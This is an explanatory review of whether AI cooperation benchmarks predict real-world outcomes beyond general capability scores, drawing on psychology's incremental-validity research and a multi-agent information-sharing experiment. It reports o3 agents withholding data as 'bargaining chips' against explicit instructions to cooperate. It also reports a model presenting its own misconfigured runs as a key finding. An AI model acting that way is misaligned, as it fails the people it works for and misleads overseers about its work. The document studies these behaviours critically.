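# Real-World Criteria for AI Cooperation Benchmarks: What Could Show That They Predict More Than General Capability

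## What incremental validity means and what could serve as a criterion

A cooperation benchmark is a standard test of how well an AI system (a model together with its instructions and the software around it) works, bargains or coordinates with people or other AI systems. Systems that do well on one test of mathematics, programming or another ability tend to do well on the rest, so a cooperation score may only repeat what is already known from those tests. To be worth having, it would need what psychologists call incremental validity, which means that it improves the prediction of some outcome outside the test beyond what other available measures already allow. No published study appears to have demonstrated this for a cooperation score for AI systems.

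### Cooperation scores and general capability scores

Suppose two AI agents each manage one person's calendar, and neither can see the other's. They exchange messages until they settle on a meeting time, and the tester measures the share of trials in which the time suits both people. The score drops by the same amount whether a pair fails because one agent doesn't share its free hours, which looks like poor cooperation, or because an agent gets a time zone wrong.

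A general capability score combines results on many ordinary tasks, most of which a system does alone, into one number. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a basket of more than 40 benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the index combines them using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. This allows systems that have taken different tests to be compared on one scale.

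We know less about what such a number measures than its precision suggests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Earlier researchers had borrowed the statistical methods that psychologists use to find mental abilities behind human test scores. Kearns found that these methods produce one dominant factor when applied to AI, and that it appears to be a proxy for model size. The factor disappeared when Kearns explicitly included size in the analysis.

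A larger model will probably schedule more meetings correctly, whether or not it shares information more readily. In a sample that ranges from very small to very large models, almost any two tests will tend to correlate strongly. The overlap between a cooperation score and a general capability score therefore depends partly on which models a researcher includes.

### From predictive to incremental validity

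A test's criterion is the outcome it is supposed to predict. For a school entrance exam the criterion might be later grades, and for the calendar test it might be how often an office's real meetings have to move. A test has predictive validity to the extent that its scores correlate with a criterion that comes later. Incremental validity, which the psychologist Sechrest named in 1963, is a stricter standard. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, a 2003 review by Hunsley and Meyer, describes Sechrest's requirements. A psychological test for applied use had to improve not just on chance but also on information that was easy to get (a brief case history, simple biographical facts, a short interview) and on simpler, less expensive tests.

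General capability scores are the most readily available information about an AI system. Developers and outside groups publish them for nearly every notable model, usually within days of release, and anyone choosing a system will have seen them. A cooperation benchmark takes extra effort, so its value lies in what it adds to those scores.

A weak correlation between cooperation scores and general capability does not establish incremental validity, although people often treat it as evidence. The benchmark may measure something new, but random numbers would also correlate weakly with general capability. Testing whether the new thing predicts anything requires a criterion. Hunsley and Meyer describe an example from intelligence testing, in which Watkins and Glutting used children's scores on the parts of an intelligence test to predict achievement in reading and mathematics. They began with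 each child's average, then added the scatter, meaning how much the part scores varied around that average. Scatter is a different quantity from the average, but adding it did not significantly improve the prediction. Adding the shape of the profile, meaning which parts were high and which were low, did significantly improve it.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies the same tradition to AI benchmarks. It adopts the view that validity belongs to an inference drawn from a score, not to the test itself. A measurement M supports an inference I only together with added assumptions A, written M ∧ A → I. The paper's procedure is to define the inference, specify the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

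The least ambitious inference from a calendar test score is that the system would do about as well on new calendars from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this generalization, and it holds if the system has not trained on the test items and there are enough items, drawn independently from one distribution. Extrapolation applies the score to other coordination tests, and requires performance to stay stable across related problems and ways of scoring. Conceptualization treats the score as a measure of cooperation itself, so the test must capture the essentials of cooperating. A decision inference is that a firm should choose its system by the score. This requires a selection rule that reflects the firm's gains and losses, treats the affected groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects.

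None of these conditions requires comparing the benchmark with another predictor. A cooperation benchmark could meet all of them, and a firm could still have picked the same system using a general capability index. Sechrest's requirement is therefore an additional condition.

In one of their case studies, researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled pictures, using the original method. Image-recognition models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept the same ranking. Prediction across systems depends much more on their ranking than on their absolute scores. A cooperation test can therefore be considerably easier or harder than real life and still be useful, as long as it puts systems in roughly the right order.

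### The arithmetic of two predictors

Let *y* be the criterion, *g* the general capability score and *c* the cooperation score, with values of all three for the same set of systems. A correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. If general capability correlates with the criterion at 0.60, it accounts for 0.36, or 36%, of the differences between systems. With both scores in a linear regression, the share rises to

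R² = (r_yg² + r_yc² − 2·r_yg·r_yc·r_gc) / (1 − r_gc²)

and the gain from the cooperation score is ΔR² = R² − r_yg².

Suppose that the cooperation score correlates with the criterion at 0.55, nearly as well as general capability does. If the two scores correlate with each other at 0.80, the top of the fraction is 0.36 + 0.3025 − 0.528 = 0.1345 and the bottom is 0.36. R² comes to about 0.374 and the gain to about 0.014. A benchmark with a respectable correlation of 0.55 has added 1.4% of the variation. If the two scores correlate at only 0.16, the same steps give 0.5569 / 0.9744, or about 0.572, and a gain of about 0.21. (The figure of 0.16 comes from an experiment on AI agents that could help one another at no cost to themselves.)

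| Correlation between the two scores | R² with both scores | Gain from the cooperation score (ΔR²) | Square root of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.572 | 0.212 | 0.46 |
| 0.40 | 0.474 | 0.114 | 0.34 |
| 0.60 | 0.416 | 0.056 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.12 |

The reason is easier to see in a rearranged form of the formula:

ΔR² = (r_yc − r_yg·r_gc)² / (1 − r_gc²)

The product r_yg·r_gc is the correlation the cooperation score would have with the criterion if general capability were the only link between them. At an overlap of 0.80 the product is 0.48, so the actual correlation of 0.55 is only 0.07 higher. At an overlap of 0.16 the product is below 0.10, so general capability accounts for little of the 0.55.

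The same expression shows why a low overlap is not enough. If the overlap stays at 0.16 but the cooperation score correlates with the criterion at 0.10 instead of 0.55, the gain is zero to four decimal places. The benchmark still measures something distinct, but that distinct part has almost no relation to the outcome.

Squaring also hides the sign of the bracket. With an overlap of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.30 between cooperation score and criterion, the bracket is 0.30 − 0.48 = −0.18, yet ΔR² is 0.09. The negative sign means that, among systems of equal general capability, those with higher cooperation scores do worse on the criterion. This could be a real effect, since an agent that scores well for being accommodating may give away too much of its principal's money (the principal is the person or firm it acts for). Reporting only the gain would make this result look like support for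 the benchmark, so researchers should report the sign as well.

Hunsley and Meyer judge the size of a gain by the semipartial correlation, which is the square root of ΔR². It is the correlation between the criterion and the part of the new score that the old one cannot account for. They suggest that a second predictor would ideally reach 0.30, and that 0.15 to 0.20 is a reasonable contribution from a third. By that guide, 0.12 is poor and 0.46 is excellent. They also cite a large review of hiring methods by Schmidt and Hunter, in which tests of general mental ability correlated with job performance at 0.51. Adding a sample of the actual work raised the combined correlation to 0.63, a ΔR² of about 0.14.

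A researcher should also enter general capability into the regression before the cooperation score, because whichever is entered first gets the credit for everything the two share. If the overlap is 0.80 and the cooperation score is entered first, it appears to account for 30% of the variation, and general capability then adds about 7%. Both numbers are correct, but neither shows what the cooperation benchmark adds. Even in the right order, a noisy measure of general capability misses some of that capability, and the cooperation score can get the credit for it. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) found in simulations that this kind of noise could make false claims of incremental validity almost certain.

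### Candidate criteria and the marks of a good one

These calculations require a criterion, *y*. For cooperation between AI systems, or between AI systems and people, there are four obvious places to look for one.

- **Deals made by deployed agents.** A company's purchasing agent leaves a record of prices, of talks that collapsed and of suppliers who came back. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept $70. The joint surplus, the total gain to both sides compared with no deal, is $30. If they settle at $80, the buyer's share of that gain, or value claimed, is two thirds. A cooperation score might predict whether deals happen at all and have no relation to who gets the better of them.
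- **Market outcomes.** Where many agents trade, a researcher can look at prices, at the number of worthwhile trades that never took place and at the total gain to everyone. Most such markets so far are simulations, which provide a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real thing.
- **Ratings by human partners.** People who have worked with a system can say whether they would do so again. Ratings are cheap to collect, though a pleasant partner and a useful one need not be the same.
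- **Output of agent teams.** Several agents may write a piece of software or a report together, and a manager can check whether it works and how much human repair it needs.

A usable criterion has to matter to someone other than the benchmark's builders. Freelance work is a helpful comparison, though it is mostly solitary. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Whether a client would accept the work has financial consequences. Incremental validity research has had the most impact in personnel psychology, and Hunsley and Meyer credit that field's progress to employers having well-defined outcomes to predict, such as job success and turnover, and strong financial reasons to predict them.

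The measurement must also be independent of the test. The standard failure is criterion contamination, in which the test results influence the criterion. In Hunsley and Meyer's example, teachers rate their pupils' intelligence after seeing the pupils' intelligence test results, which inflates the correlation between the test and the ratings. With AI systems, this could happen if a firm read the cooperation scores and gave its easiest customers to the top scorer. A subtler version, which Hunsley and Meyer call source overlap, arises when one source supplies both the predictor and the criterion. If the same language model grades the negotiations in a benchmark and later grades the deals used as the real-world criterion, its biases affect both scores, and the correlation will partly reflect how consistent the grader is. Many general capability scores rest on answers that are simply right or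 wrong, so they do not share these biases, and the comparison would unfairly favour the cooperation score.

A criterion also needs to be reliable, because noise in it lowers its correlation with every predictor. Averaging over many deals, occasions and raters reduces the noise, but there may still be a limit to how well the outcome can be predicted. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, researchers submitted 160 statistical and machine-learning models to predict teenagers' life outcomes from surveys covering 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. If the outcome of a negotiation depends mostly on the state of the market and the other side's mood, even an excellent cooperation score will add little to the prediction.

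Finally, the criterion has to vary across systems, because an outcome that is the same for all of them can't correlate with anything. When the Remote Labor Index first appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to the required standard, which left very little room to tell systems apart. In newer results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, and a benchmark could predict differences of that size. The same problem occurs when scores are uniformly high. If every system on sale closes 98% of routine orders, the completion rate is useless as a criterion, even if the orders are worth a lot of money.

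### What a general capability score can leave unexplained

A cooperation benchmark can add predictive value only if general capability leaves some real-world outcomes unexplained. Epoch AI's comparison of its own index with its own office work suggests that it does. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do themselves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though no model met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The index cannot account for the gap between the two models because their scores on it were nearly the same.

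The grading method gives the result some weight. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained in *We tried to automate Epoch*, after an earlier round, that staff assess the output against the rubric they would use for a colleague, and that a score of 100% would mean it is fine to hand the task over to the AI. That round had only 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The index matched performance on the work better in that round. The previous versions of the same two model lines, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were close on the index and both averaged 65% on the work. Across the two rounds, then, models with similar index scores performed equally only once, and two comparisons do not amount to a measured correlation.

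None of this shows that cooperation is the missing factor. The simplest alternative explanation is that systems with similar overall scores have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke the index down for the earlier pair. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. If Epoch's work relies on some skills more than the index does, two systems can tie on the index and perform differently in the office even if they treat other people and agents the same way.

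The mistakes that Hong and colleagues describe are also lapses of judgement by a system working on its own, not failures of cooperation. GPT-6 Astra, running a small experiment on other models, set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read, despite having many examples of the house style. To add to the index, a cooperation score would have to explain some of the 17 points beyond what the separate scores for mathematics and software explain, and it would be more likely to do so on work where the outcome depends on somebody else.

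## Emotional intelligence and team skill: how psychology found outcomes to test against

People routinely do work that depends on others, and employers have good reason to record how well they do it. Psychologists could therefore study whether tests of human social skill predict anything that intelligence tests miss, a question that remains open for AI systems. They have long studied this with emotional intelligence, roughly the ability to perceive, understand and regulate emotions in oneself and in others. In 1995 the writer Daniel Goleman popularised the claim that it predicts job performance better than general intelligence does. Employers began using emotional intelligence tests for hiring and training, and researchers gathered enough data on job performance, usually supervisors' ratings, to check the claim.

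### Ability tests of emotional intelligence

Two quite different kinds of test are called emotional intelligence tests. Ability tests have questions with right and wrong answers. Mixed measures cover personality and self-confidence as well as emotional skill, typically through questionnaires in which people describe themselves.

Joseph and Newman's *Emotional Intelligence* (2010) and O'Boyle, Humphrey and colleagues' *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (2011) are meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies. The later one covered 65% more studies. Both calculated how much emotional intelligence added beyond general intelligence and the "Big Five" personality traits (conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and openness). Joseph and Newman's 2015 summary, also titled *Emotional Intelligence*, sets the gains side by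 side. The last column here gives the square root of each gain, for comparison with Hunsley and Meyer's guide.

| Kind of test | Meta-analysis | Gain (ΔR²) | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, all jobs | Joseph and Newman | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Ability, all jobs | O'Boyle and colleagues | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Ability, jobs with heavy emotional labour | Joseph and Newman | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Mixed | Joseph and Newman | 0.142 | 0.38 |
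| Mixed | O'Boyle and colleagues | 0.068 | 0.26 |

Even in the most favourable jobs, the ability tests fall short of the 0.15 that the guide suggests for a third predictor. They do correlate with performance on their own. O'Boyle and colleagues found correlations of 0.24 to 0.30 for every kind of test they examined, after correcting for measurement error. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance, but intelligence and personality already predicted almost all of what the ability tests could.

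O'Boyle and colleagues still concluded that their results support the validity of emotional intelligence, partly on the basis of dominance analysis. This technique measures how much explained variation a predictor adds to a regression, averaged over every order in which the predictors could be entered. In the earlier example of two scores that correlate at 0.80, the weaker score would get credit for about 16% of the variation. That is a fair way to divide the credit, but an employer who already has the stronger score would explain only 1.4% more of the variation by adding the weaker one.

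The tiny overall gain also hides a difference between jobs. Some jobs, such as customer service, require workers to manage the feelings they show, which psychologists call emotional labour. Joseph and Newman's 2010 analysis found that people who scored higher on ability tests of emotional intelligence did better in jobs with a lot of emotional labour and worse in jobs with little, so pooling all the jobs partly cancels the two relationships. The same test can look nearly worthless, mildly useful or even harmful for hiring, depending on whose performance is the criterion.

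### Why the questionnaires seemed to do better

By the same guide, the gains from mixed measures were large. Joseph and Newman distrusted these measures because it was unclear what the questionnaires measured. They had called mixed emotional intelligence a "grab bag of everything that is not cognitive ability". They returned to the problem with O'Boyle and Jin in *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* (2015).

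They found that seven familiar quantities together explain about 62% of the variation in people's mixed scores (a multiple correlation of 0.79). The seven are general intelligence, ability-based emotional intelligence, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, self-efficacy (confidence in one's own competence) and people's ratings of their own performance. When the researchers controlled for all seven, the link between mixed scores and job performance disappeared, with a standardised coefficient of −0.02.

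The self-ratings are the most troubling part of mixed measures. A questionnaire item such as "I am good at my job" partly measures job performance, the outcome it is supposed to predict, and the answer comes from the person with the most at stake. If that person also rates their own performance, a flattering self-image raises both scores. Hunsley and Meyer warn about this kind of source overlap. In 2010 Joseph and Newman estimated the correlation between mixed measures and job performance at 0.47. The 2015 estimate, which used supervisors' ratings of performance, was 0.29. The 2015 analysis also updated the evidence, so the change of rater may not explain the whole drop.

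The questionnaires' gain in prediction disappears only when the baseline includes self-efficacy and self-rated performance, and an employer may have neither. A firm with just an intelligence test and a personality inventory might improve its hiring by adding a mixed questionnaire, and Joseph and Newman allow that it may be useful to practitioners. But the firm would be wrong to attribute the improvement to emotional skill, because a gain over two or three standard predictors can come from any familiar quantity they leave out. The same risk arises when a cooperation score is compared with a single index of general capability.

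### Collective intelligence

Supervisors rate individuals and may not see who made a team succeed. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, instead measured whole groups on tasks that produce a score. In their first experiment, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A factor analysis, which looks for a few quantities that could explain many correlated scores, produced one main factor that accounted for 43% of the variation, while the next accounted for 18%. Woolley and colleagues called the main factor collective intelligence, or *c*.

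To test whether *c* predicted performance on a task not used to calculate it, they had each group play checkers against a standard computer opponent at the end of the session. The groups' *c* scores correlated with their checkers results at 0.52, while their members' average intelligence correlated with those results at only 0.18. Since *c* and average intelligence correlated with each other at 0.19, the two-predictor formula gives a gain in explained variance of about 0.24 for *c*, larger than any in the emotional intelligence literature above.

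The second experiment had 152 groups of two to five people, and the criterion was an architectural design task. Sixty-three people also did the task alone, and their individual intelligence predicted their performance (a correlation of 0.33). For groups, the correlation between members' average intelligence and performance was 0.18 and not statistically significant, while *c* remained a significant predictor. Chance could easily produce the difference between 0.33 and 0.18 in samples of this size, so these results don't show that intelligence tests predict individual work but not group work.

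Both criteria were also laboratory exercises, and other researchers soon disputed the factor itself. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor accounts for little of the variation on many group tasks. Even this might be partly an artefact, because a group that isn't trying will do badly at everything, which makes unrelated tasks correlate. The data were also nested, meaning that observations came in clusters, which can inflate correlations.

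Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) made a larger defence in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooling 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor and reported that it predicts performance on criterion tasks outside the test. However, all 22 studies were the team's own, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that the pool left out published studies by other researchers, most of which conflict with its findings.

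Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, covered a wider range of studies. Performance on later criterion tasks correlated at 0.26 with *c* across eight samples, and at 0.06 with the average intelligence of a group's members across five. However, three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put the figure for members' intelligence at 0.28, about the same as for *c*. Around 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor every time they tried, but every independent attempt failed in whole or in part.

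The average correlation of 0.26 also combines very different results. The correlation was 0.52 for 40 groups playing checkers, 0.11 for 115 groups of students giving graded presentations, and −0.15 for 248 teams of video-game players whose learning the researchers followed for six months. Someone who had seen only the checkers result would have greatly overestimated how well the test predicts performance in a classroom.

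Rowe, Hattie and Munro ran one of the few independent tests of collective intelligence against an outcome that matters to the people involved. They tested 85 university students in 29 groups and asked them for their marks on group assignments. Two factors fitted the scores on the group tasks better than one. Individual and collective intelligence scores both correlated with the marks, at 0.40 to 0.47, but 29 groups are too few to establish whether the collective score adds any predictive power to the individual one.

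### The *Team Players* experiment

A *c* score also describes one particular group. An employer who learns that a group is excellent still doesn't know which of its members to hire, because any of them might be relying on the others. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) devised an experiment to separate a person's contribution from their partners'.

1. Each person takes tests alone on three kinds of problem: memorising words, images and stories, finding the highest value of an unknown function by entering guesses, and completing patterns of shapes. The result is a skill score *X*ᵢₖ for person *i* on task *k*.
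2. The researchers sort people into higher, middle and lower skill and draw teams of three at random, one from each band, so that the teams start out roughly equal. Each team then works on new versions of the same problems.
3. A regression predicts each team's score on a task from its members' skill on that task: *G*gₖ = αₖ Σ*X*ᵢₖ + εgₖ. The last term, εgₖ, is the amount by which team *g* beats or misses the prediction.
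4. The researchers average this excess over the three tasks, which gives one number for the team, *T*g.
5. They repeat the draw until each person has worked in up to four teams. A person's team player index, βᵢ, is the average of *T*g over those teams.

Suppose three of a woman's four teams score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations above their predictions, and the fourth scores 0.2 below. Her index is the average, 0.15. Any one of those results might be due to a gifted partner or a lucky guess. But she gets new partners at random for each team, so their influence averages out over enough teams, leaving hers. A chess grandmaster would not get a high index just for making a chess team stronger, because the regression already accounts for the grandmaster's skill.

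Four teams are too few to measure any one person precisely, so Weidmann and Deming focused on how much people differ overall. They used a statistical model to separate lasting differences between people from noise. They also simulated 5,000 random shuffles of people into teams to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The real difference was larger than in over 97% of the simulations.

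The final sample had 255 people and 343 teams. A person one standard deviation higher on the index raised a team's performance by 0.129 standard deviations, about 65% as much as the same increase in individual skill at the task. The estimate was 0.175 with a control for intelligence alone and 0.244 with no control for skill. Controlling only for intelligence would therefore have overstated the teamwork effect by about a third, because some skill at the particular tasks would have been counted as skill with people.

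Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations suggest that noise in the skill scores could also have created a false effect. Weidmann and Deming controlled for all three individual skills at once, which lowered the estimate to 0.106, and then corrected for measurement error, which raised it to 0.159.

Once the experimenters had allowed for task skill, intelligence did not predict who was a good team player (a correlation of 0.045), and neither did age, gender, education or the three personality traits they measured. Only the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test did (0.156). In this test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the emotion. But *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the test partly measures vocabulary and that many people score near the top.

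Part of the effect may come from motivation. In most teams the three members split up the memory task, each studying material the others never saw, so they could not help one another with the answers. People still remembered more when their randomly assigned teammates had scored higher on the eyes test. Weidmann and Deming paid everyone a flat sum, so an encouraging teammate may have mattered more than in a job where pay depends on output.

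The experiment's test of prediction is much weaker than its main result. Eighty-five teams did a code-breaking task that had not been used to calculate the index. Teams with a higher average index did better, by 0.145 standard deviations, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.185). Weidmann and Deming then combined the index with the eyes test into a single measure of social skill. Intelligence alone accounted for 4.7% of the variation between teams, and adding social skill raised this to 7.4%, a ΔR² of 0.027 and a semipartial correlation of about 0.16. That is a respectable gain for a single extra test, but the standard error was large enough that the true gain could be zero. Their claim that social skill matters about as much as intelligence to a team's success rests largely on these 85 teams.

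### From laboratory teams to promotions and sales

Code-breaking is a laboratory task, but in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) also followed people outside the laboratory. They ran a similar experiment with 555 participants, in which each manager led four randomly drawn teams. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised team performance by 0.22 standard deviations, after controlling for the productive skill of everyone involved.

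The researchers then looked up their participants' careers on LinkedIn. Among the 73 people analyzed, a laboratory score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.16 more promotions a year, where the average was 0.25. The association remained after they controlled for fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), age, gender, ethnicity and personality. This is close to the evidence a cooperation benchmark would need, because the score came from a controlled test of working with others, the outcome arose over years outside the experiment, and general ability did not account for the link.

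The sample was small, with 73 people, mostly in their twenties. Promotion is also an imperfect criterion for management skill because it depends on the judgement of existing managers, which Weidmann and colleagues describe as prone to well-known biases. Teams whose managers had asked for the role did 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. Among the managers who had asked for the role, those who rated their own people skills more highly performed worse, which is another reason to distrust self-description as a measure of social skill.

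Sales are harder to dispute than promotions as a measure of a manager's performance. Weidmann and colleagues used 28 months of data from a South American grocery chain to estimate each manager's effect from how a store's sales changed when one manager replaced another. A manager one standard deviation better than average was associated with about $4.1 million more in annual sales per store, or roughly 25%. The chain did not assign managers at random, so this estimate is less reliable than the laboratory one.

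The store managers, however, took three individual assessments rather than the team test. The best predictor of their results was economic decision-making, which measures how well a person divides limited attention when allocating resources. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.19 standard deviation improvement in performance. The sales figures therefore support an individual test. In the laboratory, too, economic decision-making and fluid intelligence predicted who managed well, while emotional perceptiveness, the one trait that had marked out good team players, did not strongly predict it. A test that identifies good teammates may therefore be a poor guide to who will manage well, even though both roles involve working with other people.

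## The costless-help experiment: a cooperation score with no outcome to predict

Weidmann and Deming isolated a person's contribution to a team by subtracting what the members could do alone. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried something similar with AI agents. They simulated an office where helping a colleague has no downside for the helper, then had software take over part of each agent's job to find out which part was going wrong. The 0.16 correlation between a cooperation score and general capability, used in the arithmetic above, comes from this experiment.

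### Ten copies of one model

Ten agents, all running the same model, work for 20 rounds at a fictional company. They hold 100 pieces of information among them, such as a department's budget or a region's market data. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. During its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times, and it keeps any piece it sends.

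Suppose an agent's task requires four pieces of information: market data for two regions, a quarter's sales figures, and an analysis of one group of customers. The agent already has two of them, so it looks up who has the other two and asks for them. If it receives both during the same round, it can submit the task in the next round and earn $10,000, and a new task replaces the finished one.

Yadav and colleagues instructed every agent to cooperate to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Agent *i*'s own revenue, *R*ᵢ, counts only the tasks it submits itself, while the group's revenue, *W* = Σ*R*ⱼ, is the sum over all ten agents. Sending another agent a piece leaves *R*ᵢ unchanged and can raise *W*. Unlike in a negotiation benchmark, an agent gains nothing by holding out. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent about helping, and one that follows its instructions should always help.

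To find the best possible result, the researchers wrote a script that requests everything it needs, sends everything its colleagues ask for and submits tasks at once. Each batch takes two rounds, one to request and one to submit, so 20 rounds allow ten batches. Ten agents with two tasks each per batch should therefore finish about 200 tasks (10 × 2 × 10). The script finished 204 because agents already held more of what they needed as copies spread. The researchers then ran eight models, five times each.

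| Model | Output, as a share of the script's | Requests answered | Output when software makes the requests | Output when software sends the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 94.6% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 45.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
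| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 77.0% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate of answering exceeds 100% because its agents also sent pieces that nobody had requested. OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini, but teams of o3 agents finished only a third as many tasks as teams of o3-mini agents.

### Separating willingness from competence

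A team can do badly because its agents don't send what their colleagues ask for, or because they forget to ask for what they need, ask only some of the colleagues who have it, or delay submitting finished work. The last two columns of the table show how Yadav and colleagues separated unwillingness from incompetence. In one version of the office, software asks the holders of every missing piece each round, and the agents decide whether to reply, so poor output suggests unwillingness. In the other, software truthfully answers every request, and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit, so poor output suggests incompetence.

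For o3, the two results are 15.2% and 94.9%. Its agents could request and submit almost perfectly when replies were guaranteed, so their failure was in replying. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the opposite problem, with 86.4% and 25.6%. Its agents shared readily but were poor at completing their own tasks.

Two further pieces of evidence support the diagnosis for o3. The researchers searched the private notes that agents wrote each round for language about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found it in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of data as "a great bargaining chip", although the agents had nothing to bargain over. When the researchers paid agents a bonus of $1,000 for each piece they sent, o3's output nearly tripled. A bonus cannot give a model a skill it lacks, so o3's agents must have been able to share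 more than they did without it.

However, its output also rose by 83% when the researchers left the payoffs alone and gave explicit instructions to request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. o3 may therefore have seemed unwilling partly because it misunderstood what cooperating meant in this office.

### Message load

The diagnosis is much weaker for o3-mini. It answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary version, which does not look like a refusal to help. With requests automated, its output fell to 17.2%, and Yadav and colleagues classed it with o3 as a model that withholds information or delays sending it.

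Automation also changed how much the agents had to read. The software repeats its requests every round until the missing piece arrives, so a team that falls behind receives more and more messages. For o3-mini, messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. The share of requests it answered fell to 76.5%, which could mean either reluctance or overload. But the share of ready tasks it submitted also fell, from 95.4% to 60.7%, and an agent that fails to submit a task after collecting all four pieces isn't withholding anything from other agents. When software handled the replies and o3-mini had no requests to answer, it submitted every ready task.

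The private notes also suggest overload. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes mentioned withholding or leverage, even though those runs averaged 27 completed tasks, compared with its usual 103. Paying for each piece sent raised its output by 20%. Hiding colleagues' revenues, public notices and the agent's own past notes raised it by 29%. The researchers attribute the 29% gain to less competition between agents, but hiding this information also gave each agent less to read.

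Load cannot fully explain o3-mini's collapse, because Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 faced the same software and produced over 90% of the maximum. But coping with a full inbox takes competence, so if load accounts for much of the collapse, the column that should measure willingness measures a mixture of willingness and competence. This is hard to settle because the paper's table on game length gives o3-mini's response rate in the same ten-agent, 20-round setting as 70.5%. If that figure is right, there was no drop to explain.

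The researchers also tried teams of 20, which should have increased the load. They report that the share of ready tasks submitted fell sharply, from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. But 46.8% is a different quantity, o3-mini's 187 completed tasks divided by a theoretical maximum of 400. Calculated the same way, its ten-agent figure is 51.4%, so the decline is small. The response rates for 20 agents are no more useful, because they look calculated rather than measured. Each is exactly 0.85 times the ten-agent rate, even for the script.

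### What a correlation of 0.16 can support

Yadav and colleagues compared each model's output with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They found a correlation of 0.16 (p = 0.71) and concluded that capability does not predict cooperation.

Eight models are far too few for that conclusion. The uncertainty in a correlation is usually found by converting it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which here is 0.161. The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), or 0.447 for eight models. Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.61 to 0.78. The top of that interval is close to 0.80, the overlap at which the cooperation score in the earlier worked example added almost nothing.

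The 0.16 figure is also for total output, which combines willingness with competence, so it does not show how general capability relates to willingness to help. Across the eight models, total output correlates at about 0.62 with output when software makes the requests (the researchers' measure of cooperation) and at about 0.55 with output when software sends the replies (their measure of competence).

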